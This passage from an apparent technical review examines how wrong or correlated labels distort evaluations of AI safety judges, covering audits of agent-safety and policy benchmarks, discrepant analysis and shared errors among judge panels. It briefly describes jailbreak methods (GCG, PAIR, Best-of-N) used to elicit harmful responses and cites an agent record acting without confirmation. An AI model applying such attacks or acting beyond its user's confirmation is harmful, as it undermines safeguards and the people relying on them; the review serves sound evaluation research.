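The numerator of $u$ counts healthy patients whose reference label is "diseased". When the disease is rare, there are so many healthy patients that even a small error rate among them can produce more false cases than there are real ones. A safety team therefore cannot estimate $u$ on a benchmark where half the responses are unsafe and apply the result to one where 2% are.

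*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* contains a constructed example of the effects of both independent and shared errors. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease. The reference test detects 100 of them and gives no false positives. The new test detects 160 of the 200 and has a specificity of 90%.

If the errors are independent, the new test finds 80 of the 100 patients whom the reference identified, so its measured sensitivity is the correct 80%. Its measured specificity of 82.2% is too low because many of its apparent false alarms are real cases that the reference missed. The formulas above give the same result with $u = 0$ and $v = 11.1\%$.

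In the next version of the example, the two tests' results correlate at 0.4 among the diseased patients. The new test still finds 160 of the 200 patients, but these now include 96 of the 100 that the reference found. Its measured sensitivity rises to 96.0% and its measured specificity to 84.0%, although the test is no better than before. A good set of safety labels is likely to be much more accurate than the reference in this example, so the size of the effect does not carry over to safety judges.

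Some researchers have tried to do without a trusted reference by using latent class models, which infer both patients' true status and the error rates of several diagnostic tests from the pattern of agreement among the tests. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, and Torrance-Rynard and Walter (1997), in *Effects of Dependent Errors in the Assessment of Diagnostic-Test Performance*, studied what happens when the tests' errors are dependent but the model assumes they are independent. Because agreement counts as evidence of accuracy in such a model, two tests that make the same mistakes can appear more accurate than they are, while a third test with independent errors can appear less accurate.

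Some evidence points the other way. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated tests whose errors depend on a common characteristic of the patient, much as encoded text might make a response difficult for every judge. It found that the bias from ignoring this dependence was generally small, even when the characteristic had a moderate effect. This is reassuring about moderate differences in difficulty, but less so about judges that have learned the same wrong rule, because their errors could coincide far more closely.

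The later medical literature has focused on tools. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, pair theoretical results with a web tool for visualising them. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* gives the full derivations because, it says, the earlier papers lacked the detail needed to replicate their methods easily. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, use simulations to compare two corrections for known reference errors.

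### Simulated errors in model-made labels

Radiology now has almost the same problem as safety testing. Hospitals want to check how well an image-reading model performs on large numbers of scans, and a language model can produce the reference labels by reading the radiologists' reports. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated the effects of errors in such labels in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*.

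Each simulated dataset had 10,000 cases, of which 10%, 30%, 70% or 90% were diseased. The team varied the sensitivity and specificity of the labels from 90% to 100% in one-point steps. For each combination, it calculated the best and worst scores an image-reading model could receive, depending on how far the model's errors overlapped with those in the labels. It also ran 5,000 trials in which the two sets of errors were independent.

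At a prevalence of 10%, a perfect model evaluated on labels with perfect sensitivity but only 90% specificity had a measured sensitivity of about 53%. The positive labels included 1,000 real cases and 900 false ones, so the model correctly disagreed with almost half of them. Its measured specificity stayed above 98%. At a prevalence of 90%, measured specificity instead fell to about 53% when the labels' sensitivity fell to 90%. The paper's abstract links the 53% sensitivity to labels with 95% specificity, but this appears to be a slip. The formula gives 69% at that specificity, and the paper's results section pairs the 53% figure with 90% specificity.

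When a model's errors overlap with errors in the reference labels, its measured sensitivity can be much higher than if the errors were independent. For a model with true sensitivity and specificity of 95%, tested at 10% prevalence against labels with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the numbers of cases give a measured sensitivity of 63% at worst, 65% with independent errors, and 100% at best. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for the model, and shared errors can raise its score far more than any other arrangement can lower it.

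Chavoshi and colleagues report a consistent downward bias in their random trials and warn that evaluators may underestimate good models. Those trials drew the errors independently, so the bias follows from that choice and should not be read as a general property of model-made labels. In the best case just described, labels of the same quality give a 95% model a perfect score. But at 10% prevalence, once the labels' specificity fell below 95%, no overlap of errors could bring the model's measured sensitivity up to its true value.

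The study recommends prioritising specificity when labelling rare findings. Raising the labels' specificity from 90% to 100% reduced the uncertainty in measured sensitivity by as much as 24%, while the same improvement in the labels' sensitivity reduced it by up to 6%. In a safety benchmark with few violations, experts who want an accurate recall figure should therefore concentrate on responses labelled unsafe. The experts on C-SafeQA read at least 7,500 responses, which is about the number labelled unsafe in the benchmark. Experts would still have to check some responses labelled safe to estimate how many violations those contain.

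### Flipping labels at random

A team can also test its conclusions by deliberately corrupting its labels. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *XL-SafetyBench*, which tests language models on harmful requests and cultural sensitivities in ten countries. GPT-5.2 judged the models' responses, and it agreed with a human annotator on 82.9% of 700 responses to jailbreak prompts from seven countries.

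The researchers then flipped labels at random, using error rates based on the observed disagreements, and ranked the tested models again. They ran 1,000 such simulations and included settings with higher error rates. Spearman's rank correlation between the original and simulated rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical, averaged between 0.933 and 0.975 across the settings. Another main finding also held, that models with low rates of harmful responses tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones. The correlation between the two rates was −0.810 in the original data and stayed below −0.766 in every simulation.

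These rankings compare the models that wrote the responses, not the judges, but the same reasoning explains their stability. If labels flip at the same rates for every model, every gap between models shrinks by the same factor, and random flips reverse the order only of models with similar scores. Many of the tested models had very different scores. Among the ten leading models, average attack success rates ranged from 2.8% to 98.8%. The simulation mainly confirms that random errors of this size cannot close such large gaps.

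Label errors that affect one model more than another can reverse the models' ranking, and the study acknowledges that its simulations do not rule out systematic bias. Suppose two models give unsafe responses 10% and 12% of the time, and the labels catch every violation. If the labels also wrongly mark 5% of the first model's safe responses as unsafe but only 1% of the second's, the measured rates are 14.5% and 12.9%, so the safer model appears less safe. Repeating the simulation 1,000 times with equal error rates would not reveal this problem.

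### Re-scoring 103 vision models

Correcting real labels avoids guessing how the errors are distributed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) did this with ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier classifier could not identify in any of 324 crops. About half of the images come from ImageNet's validation set, which human annotators had since relabelled from scratch. Of the 5,464 images in that half with a clear new annotation, 32% had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers.

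Guo re-scored 103 image classifiers in two ways. Lenient scoring accepted the old answers as well as the objects annotators had found, and the best classifier's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepted only the objects annotators had found and left out images that showed none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On the remaining 4,767 images, the best classifier's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the 95% interval for the change included zero.

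The one-point net change in accuracy under strict scoring could make the original labels look more accurate than they were, because two larger changes mostly cancelled out. The classifier gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for 13% of its original successes, where it had named an object that the annotators did not find in the image. The classifier and the original labels probably shared many of the errors in this second group, because two unrelated mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong answer among 1,000 possible classes. Some of the new annotations may also be wrong.

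The rankings changed less than one might expect from a 32% error rate. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models and is 1 when no pair changes places, was 0.93 under strict scoring. With 103 models, this means roughly 180 of the 5,253 pairs switched order. Models in the top ten moved by up to two places. On a sample from all of ImageNet-Hard, tau was 0.90.

Correcting the labels reversed one of Guo's results even though the rankings stayed stable. Guo compared the accuracy of 22 models trained on image-text pairs on ImageNet-Hard with what their accuracy on ordinary images would predict. The models fell 3.7 points short of the prediction with the original labels but exceeded it by 2.1 points with the corrected labels. On the half of the benchmark that people had relabelled, they fell short with both sets of labels, by 12.5 points with the original and 8.4 with the corrected.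 Two vision-language models corrected the other half, choosing among classes that an image-text model had partly proposed. The reversal could therefore reflect shared errors in the corrections as well as mistakes in the original labels.

ImageNet-Hard has so many wrong labels partly because its makers selected images that a model got wrong. A correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong, so this selection collects label errors. In the whole ImageNet validation set, 11.1% of the labels are wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Manual selection may limit the effect. ImageNet-A was also built from model failures, but people then picked out clear images, and Guo's check found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample.

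With the invented error rates for YuFeng-XGuard, wrong reference labels are again concentrated among the disagreements, on a smaller scale. The judge disagrees with the reference on about 6,050 responses. If their errors are independent, the reference is wrong on about 815 of these, or 13%, compared with 2.8% of all responses. Reviewers who reread only the disagreements would then find 83% of the wrong labels, but they would find none if the judge repeated every reference error.

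## Re-labelling studies: what reviewers found when they rechecked benchmark labels

The 2.8% share of wrong labels in the YuFeng-XGuard calculation was an assumption. A benchmark team can measure this share by having people recheck the labels and counting the changes. That count depends on which items the reviewers recheck, whether they see the existing label, and what they need to find before changing it. Three audits from 2026 made these choices differently.

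### ATBench: every label reread, with the label in view

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a test for judges of AI agents. Each item is a record of an agent using software tools to carry out a task, and the judge decides whether the agent did anything unsafe. An agent that meets a malicious instruction and ignores it counts as safe. Unsafe records are also labelled with the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm.

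The provisional labels came before the records. A planning model received a type of risk and an intended outcome, and other models wrote the user's request, the tools' outputs and the agent's replies to fit the plan. The team made safe and unsafe versions from the same scenario. A program then checked each record's format, and a language model checked that the labels matched what happened in it.

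Five reviewers from the author team, all computer science graduate students with research experience in agent safety, inspected all 1,000 records. Two of them reviewed each record independently, and a third settled any disagreement. They first checked whether the record supported its safe/unsafe verdict. If they confirmed an unsafe verdict, they also checked the record's finer labels.

The reviewers changed five verdicts (0.5%), four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. That left 503 safe records and 497 unsafe ones. They changed far more of the finer labels, 165 of 1,491 (11%), across 129 of the unsafe records. Li and colleagues conclude that the safe/unsafe labels were already fairly stable and that the automatic filters had removed many obvious errors.

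This is plausible for records written to fit a planned verdict, but the procedure also made it easy to leave a verdict unchanged. The reviewers saw the label and asked whether the record supported it, which is a weaker check than choosing a label themselves. In one example published with the benchmark, a user tells the agent to remove a named person from a support group and unassign all his tickets immediately. The agent does so without asking for confirmation, affecting 14 active tickets, and the record is labelled "unsafe". A reviewer can justify that label by the missing confirmation, but might also have accepted a "safe" label because the user's instruction was explicit.

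A smaller study by the same team gives some evidence about this effect. Three graduate students independently assigned the finer labels to 50 unsafe records, and Li and colleagues compared the students' choices with the final labels, which included the audit's corrections.

| Finer label | Labels changed in the audit | Independent choices that differed from the audited label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Source of the risk | 64 of 497 (12.9%) | 23 of 150 (15.3%) |
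| Way the agent failed | 67 of 497 (13.5%) | 49 of 150 (32.7%) |
| Resulting harm | 34 of 497 (6.8%) | 23 of 150 (15.3%) |

The independent annotators differed from the corrected labels more often than the auditors had changed the original ones. Seeing the existing labels may therefore have led the auditors to change fewer of them. The comparison doesn't prove this, because some of the differences are mistakes by a single annotator, and when two categories are both defensible, an auditor can reasonably keep the existing one while a fresh reader picks the other. A proper test would have reviewers check the same records, with random assignment deciding who sees the existing labels.

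The independent annotators worked only on records already labelled unsafe, so their choices don't test the safe/unsafe verdicts. The reviewers who overturned 0.5% of the verdicts could see the existing labels, so the true error rate may have been higher. That uncertainty hardly matters for most comparisons between judges. GPT-5.4, for example, is 15.6 points more accurate than Llama Guard 4 on ATBench, and a few wrong labels could not close that gap. But the two most accurate judges, Gemini-3-Flash (76.4%) and Gemini-3.1-Pro (75.5%), are only nine records apart. Five wrong labels could reverse their order if Gemini-3-Flash had matched all five and Gemini-3.1-Pro had matched none.

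### PolicyShiftGuard: blind answers and approved answers

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers to answer without seeing the label, and also to assess the label after seeing it. The benchmark has 2,000 items, each pairing one of 265 images with seven written policies. The correct label can change with the policies. For example, a nude in a classical painting passes a general social-media policy but breaks a strict family one.

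Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or had a medical context, and a majority vote settled their differences. An executable version of each policy then assigned labels based on these facts. Anyone can therefore trace a label to a rule, which isn't possible with the C-SafeQA release. But one wrong fact can make several labels wrong, because each image appears with about 7.5 sets of policies on average.

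In the blind task, internal reviewers saw the image and the policies and decided whether the image broke any of them. Their decisions matched the benchmark's label on 88% of items in the half that uses policies from the model's training, and on 90% in the half with new policies. In the other task, they also saw the label and marked it "qualified" if the image and the policies supported it. Under their instructions, their job was not to work out the answer independently. They approved 95% of the labels in each half.

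Blind accuracy is the share of reviewers' blind answers that matched the labels, and the qualified rate is the share of items that reviewers accepted as reasonable. Neither gives the share of wrong labels. The 12% of blind answers that differed from the label in the first half could be reviewers' mistakes, wrong labels or cases with two defensible answers. The 5% of items that reviewers rejected could include some with correct labels, since reviewers were also told to reject malformed prompts and misleading images. The 95% they accepted could include wrong labels that looked reasonable.

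Song and colleagues attribute the gap between the two figures to task difficulty. Reviewers can easily miss the correct label when a small clause changes the answer. That is plausible when a reviewer has to apply seven policies to one image, but the same gap would appear if reviewers deferred to the displayed answer. Out of 100 items in the first half, reviewers would typically disagree with 12 labels when blind and reject 5 when shown the answer. For the other seven or so, seeing the answer may have helped them notice a clause they had missed, or it may have led them to drop a valid objection.

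One way to find out would be to give a new reviewer the items on which a blind reviewer disagreed with the label. The new reviewer would see both answers in random order, without being told which is the benchmark's, then choose one and cite the clause that decides the case. The blind vote that He and colleagues used to settle conflicts works on the same principle.

Song and colleagues don't report how many items or reviewers the audit involved. If it covered 100 items in each half, the margins of error would be about six points for the 88% and four for the 95%, and the seven-point gap could be due to chance.

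The uncertainty also affects how to read the judges' scores. The smaller of the two PolicyShiftGuard models reaches 86.6% accuracy in the half with familiar policies, almost the same as the reviewers' 88%. But it was trained on labels produced in the same way as the test labels, from recorded facts and executable rules, so it may repeat the test labels' errors and get credit for them, unlike the reviewers.

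### CourtGuard: only the disagreements reread

*CourtGuard* presents an automated judge that its developers also use to audit other people's labels. The tool retrieves relevant policy passages. One model then writes an argument that a response is harmful, and another writes a defense of the response. A third model scores the regulatory threat and the practical threat from 1 to 3 each. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

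The audit covered labels that the tool disagreed with. A label was flipped only if all three human auditors agreed with the tool. The reported flip rates are 14.67% for BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat, two public safety datasets.

The meaning of these rates depends on the denominator. *CourtGuard* used 270 items from ToxicChat in its evaluation, and 39 flips out of 270 would be 14.44%. The tool's accuracy on those items was between 72% and 77%, depending on the version, so it disagreed with roughly 61 to 76 labels. No whole number of flips out of a total in that range gives 14.44%, so the denominator appears to be all the sampled items, not just the disagreements the auditors reread. If so, the auditors sided with the tool on more than half of its disagreements. The BeaverTails sample had 180 items, but no whole number of flips out of 180 gives 14.67%. That rate would fit 22 flips out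 of 150, for example, so its denominator is unclear.

Requiring all three auditors to agree before changing a label protects correct labels from a persuasive but mistaken tool, but it also leaves some wrong labels in place. If each auditor independently recognised 90% of the wrong labels, all three would recognise only 73% of them. A changed label is also not always a correction, because the original may have followed a different policy.

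The auditors reread only the items where the tool disagreed with the original label. If the tool and the label were both wrong, they agreed, so the auditors never saw the item and no voting rule could correct it. The flip rate is therefore an incomplete estimate of label error. A more serious problem arises if the developers then score the tool on the revised labels, because every flip turns one of the tool's apparent mistakes into a success. With 39 flips out of 270, an accuracy of 72% would rise to 86% without any change to the tool.

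### Discrepant analysis

Medical researchers debated this procedure, called discrepant analysis, in the 1990s. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) explain in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* that when a new test can detect infections that the reference test misses, many specimens from infected people will be positive on the new test and negative on the reference. To address this, researchers ran further tests on these specimens and reclassified the patients as infected if those tests confirmed the new result.

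The procedure was common in studies of DNA tests for chlamydia. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, showed that the procedure overestimates both sensitivity and specificity, even when a perfect test resolves every disagreement. Lipman and Astles, in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias usually favours the new test, by an amount that depends predictably on that test's accuracy.

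A perfect test doesn't help because the bias comes from the choice of specimens. Suppose an automated judge matches 850 of 1,000 labels. Reviewers reread the 150 disagreements, make no mistakes, and change 60 labels. The judge now matches 910 labels, so its accuracy reads 91%. But suppose that 40 of the 850 labels nobody reread are also wrong, and the judge made the same mistake on each of them. Its true accuracy is

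$$
\frac{850 + 60 - 40}{1000} = 87\% .
$$

The original score of 85% was two points too low, and the revised score is four points too high, so rereading the disagreements improved the labels but made the estimate of the judge's accuracy worse. In general, if reviewers correctly flip $F$ labels and $S$ shared errors remain, the revised accuracy is closer to the truth than the original only when $S$ is less than half of $F$. Here that means fewer than 30 shared errors, and the audit of the disagreements gives no information about whether there are that few.

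This may be one reason medical researchers disagreed about whether the method did more harm than good. Green and colleagues argued that it usually gave less biased estimates of specificity than using culture, the older reference test, and that little appreciable bias remained. Hadgu (2001) rejected that claim in *Discrepant analysis* and called the method unscientific.

The revised labels also distort comparisons between judges. Suppose a second judge is right on 870 of the same 1,000 items, including 35 of the 40 on which the first judge and the labels share a mistake. Against the revised labels, those 35 correct verdicts count as errors and the second judge's mistakes on the other five count as successes, so its measured accuracy is 84%. The two judges are equally accurate, but the first appears seven points better because its disagreements with the labels determined which items were rechecked.

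Rereading disagreements finds errors efficiently. In this example, reviewers find one wrong label for every 2.5 disagreements they read, but would find only about one for every 21 agreements. By reading 15% of the benchmark, they remove 60% of its errors and reduce the share of wrong labels from 10% to 4%. A team that wants cleaner labels and has little expert time should probably start with the disagreements, but it shouldn't use the corrected benchmark to report the accuracy of the judge used to find them.

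Checking a random sample of the agreements makes the score usable again. If the reviewers also read 170 of the 850 agreed items, they should find about eight errors. Each sampled item represents five, so the estimate is 40 errors among all the agreements, which puts the judge's accuracy at 87%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Without this weighting, a team that corrected only the eight labels and rescored the judge would still report 90.2%. If the reviewers found no errors in the 170, up to about 15 could remain among the 850, and the 91% would be too high by at most about 1.5 points. The reviewers should receive agreements and disagreements mixed together, with both labels hidden, for the reasons given earlier for blind audits.

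Medical studies still differ in how they handle disagreements. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 discrepant results, 34 of which remained unresolved, and then reported that agreement on positive results had improved to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated disagreements but did not use the findings to recalculate the test's performance. The BIOFIRE approach seems better for safety benchmarks too, because readers learn why the judge and the labels differed and the published score keeps its original meaning.

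### Labels that are right but measure something else

Reviewers can carefully reread every label and still miss a different kind of fault. Situational-safety benchmarks test whether a model notices that an ordinary request is dangerous in the scene shown. One item asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. The label is "safe" when the accompanying photograph was taken from above a rail yard and "unsafe" when it was taken from the track. A reviewer would have no reason to change either label.

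Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, tested how well the labels in six such benchmarks could be predicted without looking at the scene. In the chat part of MSSBench, which contains the train photographs, the unsafe images tend to be larger files. A rule that answers "unsafe" whenever an image's longer side exceeds 640 pixels matches 82.3% of the 1,200 labels. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better than the rule, at 88.4%, while two roughly tied with it and four scored lower.

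When the researchers picked the cutoff using one half of the data, they arrived at 640 pixels in 197 of 200 attempts, and it worked equally well on the other half. A system that cannot recognise trains or any other danger could therefore score 82% on this benchmark.

Barrios and Barrios also released a corrected set of 88 pairs on which the size rule does no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on this set, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 79.5%, all about the same as or better than on the full set. These three commercial models were evidently responding to something other than image size, which the original benchmark could not have shown. Other file properties of the corrected pairs still predict the label, but less strongly than image size did in the original benchmark.

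None of the other five benchmarks leaks its labels through the image files, but in some of them the label follows from the design. In MOSSBench, an item's group determines its label. In HoliSafe, the wording of the request often reveals the danger. When Barrios and Barrios removed the images, the median of fourteen open models still rated an unsafe HoliSafe item as riskier than a safe one 83% of the time. They accept that a revealing request is a legitimate part of the task, but point out that a score based on it does not test whether a model understands the image. On simulated household scenes from MSSBench, where the safe and unsafe versions have identical requests, every open model was close to chance.

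A model's label can also be correct without predicting how the model will respond to a user. The small open model LFM2.5-VL-3B classified both train scenes correctly, giving the scene on the track a 70.4% probability of being unsafe and the scene above the yard 1.8%. When given the photographer's question with no mention of safety, it recommended a shutter speed and gave no warning about standing on the track.

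The test for hidden cues needs no experts, and a team could easily run it on a text benchmark such as C-SafeQA, whose release names the model that wrote each response and any transformation applied to the prompt. Kimi-K2.5's responses are more than twice as likely to be labelled unsafe as Qwen3.5's, so the model's name alone helps predict the label. The team could give a simple classifier the model's name, the transformation and the length of the response, but none of its text. Any judge should beat that classifier's Youden's J before anyone credits the judge with recognising violations.

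## Experiments on judges: whether agreement between models shows that a label is right

When all three reference judges agree on a C-SafeQA response, their label stands unless experts sample it. This saves a great deal of work, and it is safe if the judges' errors are unrelated. Suppose each judge independently mislabels 10% of responses. All three would be wrong on one response in 1,000, or about one in 730 of those on which they agree. If they always made the same mistakes, 10% of their unanimous labels would be wrong. Experiments can show where real judges fall between these extremes, as long as the judges are compared with labels that do not come from similar models.

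### Four judges and 6,642 human labels

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested judges on the responses that attacks produce. They drew 100 harmful requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public test set, and put them to four open models, ranging from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B. They used five attack conditions:

- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged.
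- GCG adds a string of characters, found by automated search, that makes the model more likely to comply.
- GCG-REINFORCE guides that search with a judge's scores.
- PAIR has a second model rewrite the prompt repeatedly.
- Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the text and selects the response that looks most harmful to a judge.

People then rated 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. An attempt to comply still counted as harmful if its instructions would fail in practice. The research team rated 2,370 responses, and outside labellers who had passed a ten-item quiz rated the other 4,272. The team reviewed 90 of the outside ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The paper does not say whether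 the reviewers could see the original ratings.

The paper gives the total as 6,442 in one place, but the two groups of ratings add up to 6,642. It also describes the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages are evidently swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642.

Schwinn and colleagues tested Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3 on 2,746 responses. Each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so random guessing would be right half the time. On responses to direct prompts, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. A different cut-off between safe and unsafe would not have helped much. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one was between 0.48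 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

Mistakes in the human labels cannot explain results this poor. If people had mislabelled 5% of harmful and 5% of harmless responses, independently of the judges, a judge with a measured accuracy of 59% would have a true accuracy of only about 61%.

Agreement between the judges did not reliably show that they were right. On several of the 100 requests, they were almost unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels. Schwinn and colleagues report this by request, not by response, so the result does not show what share of unanimous verdicts was wrong.

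To measure shared errors more directly, the team took each judge in turn and selected the responses that the other three had all misjudged. The remaining judge was right on only 17% to 30% of these, compared with 51% to 59% of all responses. If the judges' errors were unrelated, it would have done equally well on both. Where exactly one of the other three had been right, the remaining judge was right on 34% to 45% of responses. When three judges were wrong, adding the fourth would therefore usually have enlarged the mistaken majority. In some of these cases the human label is probably wrong, since label errors tend to be concentrated where every judge disagrees with the reference, as Guo found with ImageNet.

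The team also offers a subset of 41 requests on which the judges do best, averaging 70% accuracy. Using this subset makes scores more dependable, but it removes many of the hard cases, as discarding disagreements did in *ML-BENCH&GUARD*.

### People read only the flagged responses

Another automated judge, StrongREJECT, scored the responses first, and people rated only those it classified as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues explain that most attacks fail and that reading thousands of refusals would have used up their labelling budget. In medicine, this design is called partial verification, because the result of one test determines who receives the reference test.

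The effect on a judge's score can be large. Suppose there are 100 harmful responses and 900 harmless ones. StrongREJECT flags 80 of the harmful ones and 90 of the harmless ones, and people read only those 170. A second judge flags 60% of the harmful responses, both among those StrongREJECT flagged and among those it missed. It also wrongly flags 45 harmless responses, 40 of which StrongREJECT flagged too.

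| | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy with equal classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 1,000 responses | 60% | 5% | 78% |
| The 170 that people read | 60% | 44% | 58% |

The second judge looks nearly useless on the selected responses because the selection left out almost all the easy harmless ones. It also left out the 20 harmful responses that StrongREJECT passed, so nobody can tell whether the second judge would have caught them. The near-chance accuracies in *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore don't show how the four judges would perform on all responses to an attack, let alone on ordinary conversation. They are more relevant to a team that wants a second guard model to check the responses the first one flags.

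A random sample of the responses that StrongREJECT passed would have allowed estimates of both missing quantities. C-SafeQA's audit avoids this gap because its random sample of unanimous labels includes safe ones.

The four judges are also small, specialised models, unlike the frontier models that served as C-SafeQA's reference judges. There is no reason to expect frontier models to perform near chance, but they could still make mistakes on the same items.

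### How many independent votes a panel is worth

A common way to measure shared errors is to mark each judge right or wrong on every item and calculate the correlation between pairs of judges. If a panel has $k$ judges and the average correlation is $\bar\rho$, its effective number of independent votes is

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho} .
$$

With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine votes. With perfect correlation, they are worth one.

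In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference for each of the 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly improved accuracy on this task, even with weights based on the correct answers.

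All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong. Some of the 29 may be debatable, because at least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. But even on those 179, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes, so ambiguous items don't fully explain the shared errors.

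*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested a newer panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark for this task, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with human preferences. Their average accuracy was 92% on RewardBench and 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF, with error correlations of 0.56 and 0.60. On both datasets, the three judges together were worth about 1.4 independent votes. The majority vote on PKU-SafeRLHF was right 68% of the time, which was below the judges' average accuracy.

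For a benchmark, the probability that a unanimous label is wrong matters more than the number of effective votes, which does not give that probability. The published accuracies and correlations are enough to estimate it for the frontier panel if the three judges are treated as equally accurate.

| Panel and task | Unanimous verdicts that contradict the reference | Expected if errors were independent |
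|---|---:|---:|
| Nine models, sentence relations (Kohli) | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| Three frontier models, RewardBench (Hossain and colleagues) | about 4% | 0.07% |
| Three frontier models, PKU-SafeRLHF (Hossain and colleagues) | about 20% | 6% |

Unanimous judges were usually right on all three tasks, but they were much less reliable than they would have been if their errors were independent. In the earlier invented audit of C-SafeQA, if 4% of unanimous labels were wrong instead of 2%, the number of errors left in that tier would rise from 512 to about 1,020.

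None of these tasks involves judging whether a single response breaks a written policy, so the percentages do not apply directly. C-SafeQA also contains many easy cases, since about 37% of its responses contain refusal wording and strong judges should rarely mislabel a plain refusal. The average error rate among its unanimous labels could therefore be low even if the rate for some transformations was high.

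Choosing judges from different developers does not appear to solve the problem. In Hossain and colleagues' RewardBench results, the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each consisted of models from different developers.

Weaker judges shared far fewer errors with the frontier models. The correlation between the errors of frontier and small open models was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was correct on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. Independent errors are not enough to make a judge useful, since a judge that guessed at random would also have them.

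### When the reference is the one that is wrong

Errors in the reference can also make accurate judges appear to share mistakes, because when a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the labels for pairs of responses were wrong, and each judge independently made a true error on 3.3% of pairs, the judges' measured accuracy would be 92% and their measured error correlation 0.56, the same as the frontier panel's results on RewardBench. In that case, nearly all the unanimous verdicts that contradicted the reference would be correct.

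This is a realistic concern. Hossain and colleagues used the second version of RewardBench, which Kohli avoided because some of its labels come from language models, including agreement between GPT-4o and Claude on factual questions. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of random label errors on their panel of ten open-model judges, and flipping up to 10% of the labels moved the average correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. However, those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so a few wrong labels would make little difference to their results but would matter far more for judges that are right 92% of the time.

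Kohli's results make it unlikely that wrong labels account for all of the correlation, because the panel shared errors even on items where most of the 100 annotators agreed. The question is still open for the frontier panel. To settle it, people could reread the roughly 15 RewardBench pairs on which all three judges appear to contradict the reference label, without being shown that label or the judges' verdicts.

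### Finding errors behind a unanimous vote

Some mistaken agreements show signs that a team can detect without knowing the right answer. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) calculate a risk score for each panel decision from three signals: how undecided the panel is after accounting for the judges' confidence, how far each judge departs from what the other judges' answers predict, and how much the answers change when someone reorders the options or rewords the instructions.

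In one case, every judge chose the same wrong answer, but their preferences were unusually sensitive to changes in how the question was presented, and the risk score marked the case for human review. Across five benchmarks, none of them about safety, the score was better than four alternatives at separating right from wrong verdicts when at least 80% of the judges agreed.

The score can be used to choose extra cases for review, but it does not replace a random audit. Even among the half of items with the lowest risk scores, the majority verdict was wrong on 6% to 24%, depending on the benchmark. A mistake that every judge makes confidently, whatever the wording, receives a low score. Judges could make this kind of mistake if they all apply the same standard of safety instead of the written policy.

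### Judges that keep their own idea of safety

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow a policy when it differs from the standard they learned in training. The 13 judges included general models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three models made for safety classification. In most of the tests, the judges decided whether a user's request was unsafe. One dataset also included models' responses, and the results were similar.

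The researchers began with an ordinary safety policy covering five categories of risk, then compared it with four other conditions:

- The judge received no policy at all.
- Any mention of self-harm became safe and any mention of sexual content became unsafe.
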